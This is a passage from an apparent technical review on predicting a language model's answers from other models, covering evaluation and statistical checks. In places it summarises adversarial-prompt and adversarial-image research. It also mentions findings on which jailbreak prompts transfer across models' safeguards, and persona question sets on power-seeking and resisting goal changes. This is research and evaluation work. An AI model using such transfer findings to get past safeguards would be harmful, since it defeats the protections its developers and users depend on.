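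The corrected average held up best because it starts from the target's actual score and uses the reference models only to adjust it. It beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks but reduced error by only 13% on average, compared with 30% for the random mix. With 200 questions, the advantage for stronger targets almost disappeared.

Bowyer and colleagues found much the same on seven datasets. Their own method had done best on ordinary targets, but its error was 11.4 when they used 30 references from the weaker half. The plain average had an error of 3.8 and the corrected one 3.6, a difference too small to separate them reliably.

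These tests concern total scores, but polling reference models for individual answers has a similar limit. If a target answers 90% of questions correctly and a reference answers 60% correctly, their answers can match on at most 70% of the questions. Prediction is hardest on questions that only the target can solve. If none of the references gave the correct answer, no vote among them can produce it.

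Adding a strong reference model might solve this problem, but adding more weak ones wouldn't. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models' errors resembled each other far more than they resembled small models' errors, so a single rival released at about the same time as the target could be more useful than dozens of older or smaller models.

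## Why prediction weakens on adversarial questions

Adversarial questions affect prediction differently depending on how they are made. In an experiment by Ho on questions about personality and politics, adding a hostile prefix made a model's stored answers useless for predicting its new ones, but most of the models agreed more with one another. Other adversarial questions make the models disagree, and some only appear to do so.

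### Ho's persona questions

Ho's experiment, published in April 2024, tested nine models that are now old and mostly small. Ho asked each model whether it would say a given statement, and the model answered yes or no. The statements came from nine sets covering agreeableness, openness, risk-seeking, risk aversion, liberal politics, conservative politics, opposition to immigration, willingness to copy oneself, and resistance to having one's goals changed. Ho used the first 200 from each set, 1,800 in all.

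Polling other models worked only moderately well. The highest correlation between two models was 0.76, for versions of Google's Flan-T5 with 0.8 and 2.8 billion parameters. Qwen models correlated most with other Qwen models of similar size. GPT-4 Turbo correlated weakly with two of the Flan-T5 models, and an older GPT model correlated weakly with every other model. Each correlation is between only two models, so an average of several reference models might have predicted better.

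Similar-question lookup, which used the target's own answers to the closest stored statements, usually did better than polling. Near-duplicates helped somewhat, since the closest stored statement typically had a similarity of about 0.9. When Ho ignored stored statements with a similarity above 0.9, correlations that had been above 0.85 fell by only about 0.02, while those below 0.7 fell by about 0.10. With a limit of 0.8, correlations fell by about 0.20, but lookup still beat polling for every model except Qwen1.5-14B-Chat.

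The way the question sets were made probably favoured lookup, because a new statement was likely to have a close match among the stored ones. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 5,000 statements that a person with a given trait would agree with and 5,000 that the person would reject. A second model scored how clearly each statement belonged on its side, and the researchers kept at most the 500 clearest from each. Human reviewers found 95.5% of the results correctly labelled, but they also noticed limited variety and that most statements expressed a strong form of the trait.

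### What the prefix changed

Ho then put a short prefix invoking an extremist persona in front of every question. Most models' answers shifted substantially on agreeableness, openness, liberal politics and immigration. Lookup from the answers without the prefix now performed poorly for most models. Some correlations were negative, mainly on agreeableness, so models tended to reject statements like those they had accepted before.

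The average similarity between a question and its closest stored match also fell, from about 0.9 to about 0.7. A drop like this can serve as a warning, but it doesn't explain why lookup failed on questions where the prefix changed the answers. Lookup had still been useful when Ho excluded every match above 0.8, and with the prefix it remained mostly accurate on questions about resisting changes to one's goals, where the answers changed little.

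Meanwhile, the models' answers generally correlated more with one another than they had without the prefix. The only exception was Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. Ho's likely explanation is that adversarial prompts draw similar extreme behaviour from different models. This invented example shows how both results can occur together:

| Statement | Model A | Model B | Model A with prefix | Model B with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
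| I like helping strangers | yes | yes | no | no |
| I try to see the best in people | yes | no | no | no |
| Other people's feelings don't matter | no | no | yes | yes |
| I enjoy humiliating people | no | no | yes | yes |

B's answers match A's on three of the four statements without the prefix and on all four with it. But A's answers without the prefix wrongly predict every one of its answers with the prefix.

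The split of a model's leaning into a shared part c and an own part d gives the same result in numbers. If both parts have a variance of 1, two models have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Now let a prefix reverse the shared part and double it, from c to −2c, while leaving each model's own part alone. The shared variance becomes 4, so the correlation between models rises to 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The correlation between a model's leanings with and without the prefix is

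(−2 × 1 + 1) / √(2 × 5) = −0.32.

Ho's comparison gave polling an advantage, because the reference models had answered questions with the prefix, while the stored answers used for lookup came from questions without it. Polling would presumably have failed too if the reference models had answered without the prefix. Lookup's accuracy recovered once the store contained the target's answers to prefixed questions.

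At the same time, Ho switched from measuring similarity with text embeddings to measuring it with the target's own activations at the very start of the network. But these activations had predicted answers to ordinary questions less well than embeddings had, so the recovery probably came from the new stored answers rather than the new similarity measure.

### How far the result extends

Ho tested only one prefix, which asked for a persona with well-known views. It directed every model toward the same views, which many other adversarial prompts wouldn't do. Newer chatbots might also differ in whether they adopt the persona or refuse. Yes/no answers can't show that difference, and the lookup test predicted log-probabilities, which can be calculated even for a model that would otherwise refuse.

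The quality of the questions is another limit, mainly because repetitive or unusually clear statements can make answers look easier to predict than they would be on more varied questions. Wrong labels in the persona sets wouldn't affect the correlations, because polling and lookup compare answers only with other answers. Ho found questions with missing text and unfilled templates, but these came from a related collection about the risks of advanced AI, which the experiment didn't use.

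Results can also depend on who wrote the questions. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* compares the human-written and model-written questions in the related collection. On questions meant to measure the same inclination to seek power, Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The human-written questions weren't necessarily better, since a model that graded the questions gave them lower scores on average. But a predictor's accuracy on one of these sets could easily be a poor guide to its accuracy on the other.

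### Three kinds of adversarial question

Ho's prefix put the same pressure on every model. Someone could instead tune an input to one model or select existing questions that models get wrong.

| What somebody did | What happens to the answers | What happens to polling |
|---|---|---|
| Put the same pressure on every model | They change, often in the same direction | It can still work if the reference models face the same pressure |
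| Tuned an input to one model | That model's answer changes and most others stay the same | It fails for that model |
| Selected questions that a model failed, or on which models disagreed | Nothing changes | Agreement is low because of the selection |

### Pressure on every model

Models under the same pressure keep agreeing only if they give in on the same questions. For example, two models might normally give identical answers, but each adopt the wrong answer on 30% of questions when the prompt suggests one for every question. If they give in on the same questions, they still agree on everything. If they give in independently, they agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of questions. If they never give in on the same question, they agree on only 40%. Their scores fall by the same amount in all three cases.

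A fall in every model's score therefore isn't enough to show that polling will still work. *XYEval* (2026) describes tests in which five recent models received misleading advice. The table shows how much their scores fell, relative to their scores without the advice, on Humanity's Last Exam and on τ²-bench, which tests agents that deal with customers.

| Model | τ²-bench | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
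| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.2% | 11.6% |

Bad advice lowered every score, but the models ranked differently by size of drop on different tests. GPT-5.5 had the second-smallest drop on τ²-bench and the largest on Humanity's Last Exam. A model's resistance to bad advice on one test therefore does not reliably predict its resistance on another.

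These scores don't show whether the models failed on the same questions. Each model also generated its own advice, so the advice differed between models. To find out whether polling other models would still predict a model's answers, researchers would have to give every model the same advice and record which answers changed.

Adding the same text to a question can affect different models differently. When researchers put invented words in front of test questions, as described in the previous section, the changes in two models' performance were unrelated on average. Ho's result was different, perhaps because the persona prefix had a meaning that the models could act on in the same way, while the invented words had none.

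### An input tuned to one model

If someone tunes an input so that only the target's answer changes, the reference models answer as usual and polling predicts the target's usual answer. Weighting the reference models' answers differently won't help, because none of those answers reflects the change.

An input tuned to one of the reference models, rather than to the model being predicted, harms prediction less. A predictor that copies that reference model will fail, but one unusual answer usually won't change the majority answer of ten references. If several of the ten are adapted from the affected model, their answers may all change together, which is another reason to choose reference models from several families.

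Researchers have studied adversarial inputs most thoroughly in image classification. There, an adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier mislabel it. The example transfers if another classifier also mislabels it.

An adversarial image that fools one network won't necessarily fool another. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compares several methods for making these images, using independently trained networks. One method fooled the network it targeted more than 99% of the time. The paper suggests that the more reliably a method fools its target network, the less its images may transfer to other networks, perhaps because they depend on details those networks lack.

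Adversarial examples don't always transfer between models, even when the models share a design and training data. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work by Nakkiran and colleagues, who made images that fooled one network but not another with the same architecture and training set. A reference model can therefore be very similar to the target and still answer differently on an input tuned to fool the target alone.

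### Why adversarial images transfer

Many adversarial images do transfer, and a simple classifier shows why similarity matters. It multiplies each pixel value x by a weight w and adds up the results,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and labels the image "cat" if the score is above zero. Somebody who changes every pixel by a small amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by

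ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, then changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 1. Each change is tiny, but the 10,000 reductions add up.

A second classifier, whose weights are also 0.01 or −0.01, may react to the same altered image. If its weights have the same sign as the first classifier's on 80% of the pixels, 80% of the changes lower its score and 20% raise it, so the score falls by 0.6. If the signs match on only half the pixels, the changes cancel and the score stays the same.

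Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave in a roughly linear way. They also suggested that networks trained on the same data for the same task learn similar functions, which would explain why adversarial examples that fool one network often fool others. But similar weights may be common only in simple cases. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) reports later research that found no similarity in weights between models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

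Networks with different weights can still switch labels at nearly the same point. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far they could change an image before a model's label changed. The points where different models switched labels were close together in every kind of direction they tested, including harmless ones. The harmful changes to an image spanned about 25 independent directions, and two models shared a significant fraction of these. The more such directions each model has, the more likely the models are to share some.

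Tramèr and colleagues also found cases where adversarial examples did not transfer between models. In one, according to Waseda and colleagues, Tramèr's team trained a linear model and a quadratic model on images of handwritten digits with artificial patterns added. They could then make images that fooled either model without fooling the other, possibly because the two had learned different features.

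### Shared but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data. They label two classes y = 1 and y = −1 and define a feature as a function f that gives each image x a number. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, which means it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker changes each image, within a set limit, to lower y × f(x) as much as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Training still leads networks to use it because it improves accuracy on ordinary images.

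They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes:

1. Take a training image and choose a class at random.
2. Change the image slightly, so that a normally trained network puts it in the chosen class.
3. Give the image that class as its new label, so that a picture of a dog might now carry the label "ship".
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary ones.

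Most of the new labels look wrong to a person, yet the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The slight changes must therefore have contained patterns that help distinguish real images.

Ilyas and colleagues then connected these patterns to transfer. They used a network called ResNet-50 to make relabelled images, and trained five kinds of network on them. The kinds that learned most from these images were also the kinds that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often when the networks were trained normally. This fits the idea that similar networks rely on the same fragile features, although five kinds of network is a small sample. By contrast, training on Nakkiran's non-transferring images didn't produce a good classifier.

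### The same wrong answer

When an adversarial image fools both models, the reference model's answer predicts the target's only if both give the same wrong label. If the reference labels the image "dog" and the target labels it "frog", the prediction is wrong. Waseda and colleagues measured how often each outcome occurred, using images that every model had originally classified correctly.

When an image fooled both networks, it usually led them to the same wrong label, and this happened more often when the networks were more similar. Similarity was measured by how far an image had to change before each network's label switched. The difference between two networks on this measure had a correlation below −0.90 with their rate of identical mistakes. The test is demanding but slightly circular, because the measure uses the same kind of change as the adversarial images.

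Even very similar networks sometimes made different mistakes. In one test, two networks had the same architecture and starting weights, but about 20% of the images that fooled one led the other to a different wrong label. Making larger changes to the images increased the share of identical mistakes but did not reduce the share of different ones. Waseda and colleagues attribute the different mistakes to non-robust features. An altered picture of a cat may contain weak patterns of both a dog and a frog, and networks that weigh these patterns differently will choose different labels.

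Predicting transfer from a general measure of similarity is harder. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) used CKA to compare the internal representations of many image networks. Most pairs scored close to the average of 0.45, and all scored between 0.32 and 0.57. For some types of attack, a decision tree predicted the rate of transfer with over 90% accuracy. But the results varied between subsets of the data, so the same predictor may not work on new networks or attacks.

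In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found across 20 open models that the more similar two models were on harmless prompts, the better one could predict which adversarial prompts would affect both models' safeguards.

### Questions selected because a model failed

Agreement can also fall without changing any question or model. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and both are wrong on 5% of all questions. Both are right on 100 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 85%, so they agree on at least 85%. If they always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, they agree on 90%.

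Now keep only the questions that the first model failed. The second model answered half of these correctly, so the two can agree on at most half. Other selection rules give other limits:

| Questions kept | Number out of 100 | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 85% | 90% |
| The first model was wrong | 10 | 0% | 50% |
| At least one model was wrong | 15 | 0% | 33% |
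| Both models were wrong | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| The models gave different answers | 10–15 | 0% | 0% |

If the first model's error rate is e and both models fail on a share b of the questions, they can agree on at most b/e of the questions that the first model failed. For example, if each model fails on 10% of the questions and both fail on 5%, the limit is 50%. If their errors were independent, both would fail on only 1%, and the limit would be 10%. Two models with closely related errors can therefore still appear to disagree badly on a test built from one model's failures.

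The same problem affects questions chosen because models disagree on them, such as the requests that drew widely different responses from twelve models in the stress tests of model specifications.

Knowing how the questions were selected can sometimes make an otherwise poor prediction accurate. If a yes/no test contains only questions that the target answered wrongly, and the target gives the same answer each time it is asked, its answer is always the opposite of the answer key. On four-option questions, predicting which wrong option the target chose still requires the reference models.

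### Bad luck in the selection

When a model's answers vary from run to run, selection also picks out questions that the model answered badly by chance. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of giving a bad reply to each of 1,000 prompts, a developer who runs each prompt once and keeps those that led to a bad reply will keep about 100. Running the same model on those 100 again will produce only about 10 bad replies.

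A new model with the same behaviour would also give about 10 bad replies, so it would seem to have removed 90% of the problem. Polling would look inaccurate too, because the old model's stored replies to these prompts are all bad and most of the new model's are good. Running the old model again on the selected prompts would avoid this mistake, because both models would then be measured after the selection.

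### Tests built against one model

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied how selecting questions with one model affects other models' results. It used 18 language models, small by today's standards, and four existing tests of language understanding and common sense.

To filter the questions, the researchers trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of them. They removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right, then repeated the process on the rest. They tested all 18 models on the questions that remained.

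The filtered questions were harder for almost every model, and filtering with a stronger model usually made them even harder. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Much of what makes a question hard for one model therefore makes it hard for others.

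The filter particularly disadvantaged the model used to build it. Apart from the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom, models typically dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. The researchers had trained the tested copies separately from the copies used for filtering, so bad luck in a single training run can't explain this. The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filtering model, partly because their scores had become so close.

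Phang and colleagues measured accuracy rather than agreement. Highly accurate models agree on many questions because they share correct answers, but two models that are each right on only 45% of questions may have no correct answers in common. They could still agree by choosing the same wrong answers, which accuracy doesn't measure.

Some of the questions left after filtering may not have had a clear answer. Human annotators disagreed more about the filtered set, especially when the filtering model was strong. On an ambiguous or mislabelled question, several models may give the same reasonable answer and all be marked wrong. Filtering can therefore lower accuracy more than it lowers agreement between models.

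Questions that people write to defeat a particular model have a similar effect. In two rounds of the ANLI test, the writers tried to make the model RoBERTa-Large fail and saw whether it answered each question correctly. Most other models later scored near chance on these questions, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. Phang and colleagues could examine only two models used in this way, so the evidence is weaker than it is for filtering.

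### Filtering against a weaker model

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows that one model's failures can reveal very little about a stronger model. The study used 11,990 four-option questions from an official exam for Ukrainian judges. To find questions that a model could answer from the options alone, Ovcharov hid the question text and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options eight times, shuffling their order. Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku got right at least five times.

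On the 8,128 remaining questions, Haiku picked the correct option 20.4% of the time with the question hidden, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used to select the questions, picked it 51.5% of the time. Because their accuracies differ by 31 percentage points, the two models could have given the same answer on at most 69% of these questions.

Ovcharov tested 18 models on the remaining questions, and most did little better than guessing once their preferences for certain option positions were taken into account. Only GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did much better than guessing. By contrast, 11 of 12 models answered between 52% and 79% correctly on a sample of the questions that the filter had removed.

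When Haiku answered a question correctly, other models were likely to do so too, but its failures did not reliably predict failures by the strongest models. If the same holds for ordinary questions, a weak reference model's correct answers tell us more about how a stronger target model will do than its wrong answers. A test made only of questions the weak model got wrong would leave out the questions on which it best predicts the stronger model.

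## Checking a prediction before relying on it

Most checks on a predictor need only stored answers, so they take very little work and should come first. But you can't tell from stored answers whether the target now behaves differently from every reference model, so the last check is always to ask the target something new.

### Compare it with simple baselines

Weather forecasters judge a complicated model by how much it improves on two crude forecasts: tomorrow will be like today, and tomorrow will match the historical average for the date. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) applies the same standard to predictions about people's lives. It defines skill as the share of variance a model explains minus the share a one-variable benchmark explains.

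The simple baselines for predicting a model's answers resemble those for weather forecasts. One baseline repeats the target model's own past answer, either to an earlier wording of the question or from an earlier version of the model, much like forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. Another predicts the reference models' most common answer, which corresponds to forecasting the historical average. If there is an answer key, a third baseline always predicts the correct answer.

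Suppose a predictor is right on 92% of questions. The correct answer would have been right on 85%, the modal answer on 89% and the target's past answer on 90%, and the noise ceiling is 95%. The predictor has achieved

(92 − 90) / (95 − 90) = 40%

of the possible improvement over the best baseline.

A lead over a baseline can also be luck. Suppose the predictor gets 80 of 100 questions right and the baseline gets 74. Only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. If the predictor alone was right on 10 and the baseline alone on 4, two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, 18% of the time.

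### Hold out whole groups of questions

The usual way to test a predictor is to fit it on a random 80% of the questions and test it on the rest. This overstates lookup's accuracy on new questions when the store contains near-duplicates. If every question appears in ten wordings, the chance that a test question's other nine wordings are all in the test set too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million, so lookup can almost always copy the answer from another wording in the fitting set.

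Variants of the same question can easily end up in both the pilot and held-out sets. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) describes a test built from variants of school mathematics problems. The first analysis split the test by variant, so most or all of the roughly 35 original questions in the pilot set also appeared in the held-out set in another form. Splitting by original question left the main result unchanged but made a correction for repeated attempts look less accurate.

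Splitting data randomly into fitting and test sets can hide a complete failure. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026), a program that stored the rule for each pair of digits solved every two-digit addition in a random test set. It failed when the test set contained entire patterns missing from the fitting set, such as particular chains of carried digits.

Other methods can lose more accuracy than lookup when the fitting data has no questions from the test. *LLM Router* (2026) compares several routers, which choose a model for each question. When the fitting data included part of Humanity's Last Exam, lookup scored 29.8% on that exam and a latent-factor method scored 41.6%. Without any questions from the exam, the latent-factor method fell to 19.0%, below lookup at 23.4%.

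The held-out group has to be as unusual as the questions the predictor will be used on. The paper's router lost 0.7 points on new subject categories within one exam, but 11.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

The same precaution applies to models as to questions. If the target is adapted from Llama, a test that keeps other Llama adaptations among the references gives little evidence of how well the method would predict a target without close relatives. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind for programs that forecast training runs. One program's skill score was 0.79 when it had been given related runs and 0.28 when it had not, although part of the difference came from random variation in training the program.

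| What to hold out | What a random split can hide |
|---|---|
| Every wording of a question | Copying the answer to a near-duplicate |
| A whole topic or benchmark | Relying on the target's average for a familiar type of question |
| All models from the target's family | Copying a close relative |
| All models released after the target | Using references that would not have existed yet |

Someone who expects a new model to face new topics should test the predictor on models and topics it was not fitted on, both at the same time. A predictor can pass a test with only new models and another with only new topics, but still fail when both are new, because it has no related model or question to copy from.

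### Resample models instead of pairs

Studies of agreement often report an average over many pairs of models. 38 models form 703 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each model appears in 37 of them. A model whose answers are unusual lowers agreement in all 37 of its pairs.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the agreement of models i and j is

μ + uᵢ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the average, u is how conventional each model is, and e is specific to the pair. If u and e are independent with variances σᵤ² and σₑ², the variance of the average over all pairs of M models is

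4σᵤ²/M + 2σₑ²/(M(M − 1)).

With 38 models and standard deviations of five percentage points for both u and e, the standard error is 1.6 points. Treating the pairs as independent gives 0.3 points, which is too small by a factor of five.

Tieman and Markou avoided this by drawing 38 models at random with replacement, pairing them all with each other and recalculating their result. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the range covering the middle 95% of the results. When a model was drawn more than once, they left out its pairing with itself, which would have counted as unusually high agreement.

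The resulting interval covers uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of questions. Covering both requires resampling the questions too, with all versions of the same original question kept in one group.

### Watch for signs of a shift

Low similarity to the stored questions is one sign that a prediction may fail, and it occurred when Ho added the hostile prefix. But high similarity is only weak evidence that a prediction is reliable. Adding "not" to a question can reverse its answer while barely changing its embedding, and an input tuned to one model may look almost the same as the original. Low similarity can also be a false alarm, since models can agree completely on a topic that nobody has asked about before.

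Disagreement among the reference models is another sign that a prediction may be unreliable. If they split 5 to 5, a vote among them can't confidently predict the target's answer. But checking for disagreement won't catch the most dangerous case, in which every reference model gives the same answer and the target gives a different one. This can happen when someone has tuned the input to the target, when the target is strong enough to avoid a mistake that all the references make, or when its developer has changed how it handles a topic.

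Suppose the reference models all agree on 70% of questions, and the target model gives a different answer on 5% of those. On the other 30%, the predictor is wrong 40% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, it then makes 35 errors where the references agree and 120 where they disagree, so more than a fifth of its errors occur without any disagreement to warn the user.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* estimated the risk of each predicted benchmark score from how much different prediction methods disagreed and how much data there was on similar models and benchmarks. Together, these identified the safe predictions better than either did alone. The median error was 4.6 points overall, but 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated risk. All the methods relied on the same table of scores, however, so their agreement couldn't reveal a change that the table didn't contain.

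### Ask the target some fresh questions

Only new answers from the target model can reveal where it differs from all the reference models. The first check should use a random sample of the questions the predictor will be used for, because a sample of suspicious questions would make the predictor look worse than it is.

Suppose a predictor was 92% accurate on familiar questions and gets 80 of 100 fresh ones right. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion, is

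[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. This gives 71% to 87%. If the true accuracy were still 92%, a score of 80 or lower would happen only about once in 9,000 tries, so the drop is real.

| Fresh questions | Correct predictions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67–89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
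| 400 | 320 | 76–84% |

With 20 questions, the same 80% score is much weaker evidence. A predictor that was still 92% accurate would score 80% or lower about 7% of the time. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many questions.

The simpler formula that many evaluations use, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small samples. If a predictor gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an interval of exactly 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated many small tests and found that even with 100 questions, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

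Related questions provide less information than independent ones. Suppose the 100 fresh questions are 20 questions, each worded five ways, and the results for two wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The sample then provides as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33, independent questions, and the interval widens to 64–90%.

If accuracy has dropped, asking the reference models the same 100 questions shows whether they still agree with the target. If they do, the fitted rule has failed, and refitting it on some of the fresh answers should help. If they don't, polling has become less accurate. Asking the target each question several times shows whether its noise ceiling has fallen.

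The tester can use further queries on the cases where an unnoticed failure would do the most harm, such as questions on which the references all agree. If the target matches them on all 50 of a random sample of these questions, it probably differs on fewer than 6% of the rest. An overall accuracy figure must weight each kind of question by how common it is, not by how many the tester asked. If 30% of questions carry a warning, and the predictor is right on 60% of those and 94% of the others, its overall accuracy is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 94% ≈ 84%.

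Fresh answers also improve the predictor, but the reported gains can be overstated. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, the median error for newly released models fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, the calculation included the known scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with only 21 scores, ten of them known, this alone would bring the median close to the smallest of the errors on the 11 scores that were actually predicted.

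### Rare answers need a different test

Suppose the target gives a harmful answer to 10 of 10,000 questions. Always predicting "harmless" is 99.9% accurate but misses all ten. A predictor that catches eight of them but raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless answers is far more useful, yet only 99.0% accurate. So for rare answers, a tester should report what share of them the predictor caught and what share of its alarms were correct. For the second predictor, those figures are 80% and about 7%.

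It takes thousands of fresh queries to learn much about rare answers. A hundred queries without a harmful answer show only that the rate of harmful answers is probably below 3%. If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 questions, a tester needs about 3,000 random queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reduce the number of queries by searching in stages:

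1. Draw a list of random numbers and use the token embeddings of a small "surrogate" model to turn it into a prompt of 40 tokens.
2. Send up to 1,000 such prompts to the target and score how extreme each response is, for example by its length.
3. Keep the most extreme tenth, and change their random numbers slightly to find more prompts with responses at least as extreme.
4. Repeat until enough responses pass the chosen threshold, then multiply the probabilities of the stages.

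For Qwen3-14B, the first stage kept responses of at least 330 tokens, and the second kept those of at least 562. In the final set, 39.4% of responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a response that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394, or about 0.4%. This estimate took 2,800 queries.

The surrogate determines which prompts are likely, rather than predicting what the target will do, so a different surrogate gives a different estimate. Qwen3.8-27B fell into extreme repetition on 5.0% of prompts with one small Qwen surrogate and on 0.09% with another. Changing the surrogate moved estimates in the study by up to a factor of about 100. Eshra and colleagues warn that none of these figures is a rate for ordinary use.

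The method is better suited to comparing models on the same prompts. Among ten open models tested with the same surrogate, the share of responses that reached 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.1% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. An average of the other models' rates would have predicted either of these two rates poorly.

### Predicting an answer and trusting it

A correct prediction that the target will say "yes" is no evidence that "yes" is true. In *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), five open models were better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying the right answer. The models also tended to agree when there was no right answer. When they were shown 32 random characters and told to choose A, B, C or D, the correlation between two models' choices was as high as 0.35 for some pairs.

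Agreement is some evidence of correctness, but the strength of that evidence varies widely. Ding analysed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 models, which 53 people had collected by asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA, a four-option science test, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

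The largest model gave the most consistent answers, but its consistent answers were among the least reliable. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, 28% of its answers at that level of agreement were wrong. Some of the consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across all orders on only 56% of questions.

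Asking a model from another company doesn't remove the problem. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of these. About five would be expected by chance. Ding reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with each of three Claude models on 48–63% of the questions, so the ten shared wrong answers were between a third and almost half of all the answers that GPT-4.1 and Sonnet agreed on. The sample is small, and some of the answer keys may be faulty.

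Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data and found that much of this false confidence arose because models tended to choose the same wrong options repeatedly. On GPQA, knowing which wrong options GPT-4.1 tended to choose on each question was enough to reproduce 81–93% of the agreement among its samples when the majority was wrong. Asking the model again won't expose such errors, though they are easy to predict from its past answers.

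Agreement is better evidence when wrong answers scatter. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, models the chance that all M models give the same wrong answer as

sᴹ × the chance that all M are wrong,

where s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. Take four models that are each right 80% of the time, with s = 0.8. If their errors are independent, they are all wrong on 0.16% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.07%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, these figures rise to 7.0% and 2.9% in Liu's model.

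Liu tested four models from different companies and found that how often they all gave the same wrong answer varied with the type of question. This never happened on 60 AIME questions, which each have 1,000 possible answers, but it happened on 3.0% of GPQA questions, 4.0% of olympiad problems and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. The majority was right on only 45.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions, so at least 24% of the unanimous answers there were wrong. That score is low for such models, and problems with reading their answers may have added to the errors.

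This helps explain why Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy from majority votes while Liu did. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues mainly tested yes/no questions, where everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was 5.7%, far below what guessing would achieve. The exam's creators had kept questions that leading models failed, so agreement on an answer was evidence against it.

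Disagreement between models is often more informative than agreement, because when a question has a single right answer, at least one of the models must be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes using disagreement to choose which program translations to check, and found the first silent error this way. Unanimous answers can also be worth checking when they contradict an answer key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that three models agreed on the same unofficial answer for about 8% of questions. The paper refers these questions to human reviewers and does not assume that the models are right.

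### When to abstain

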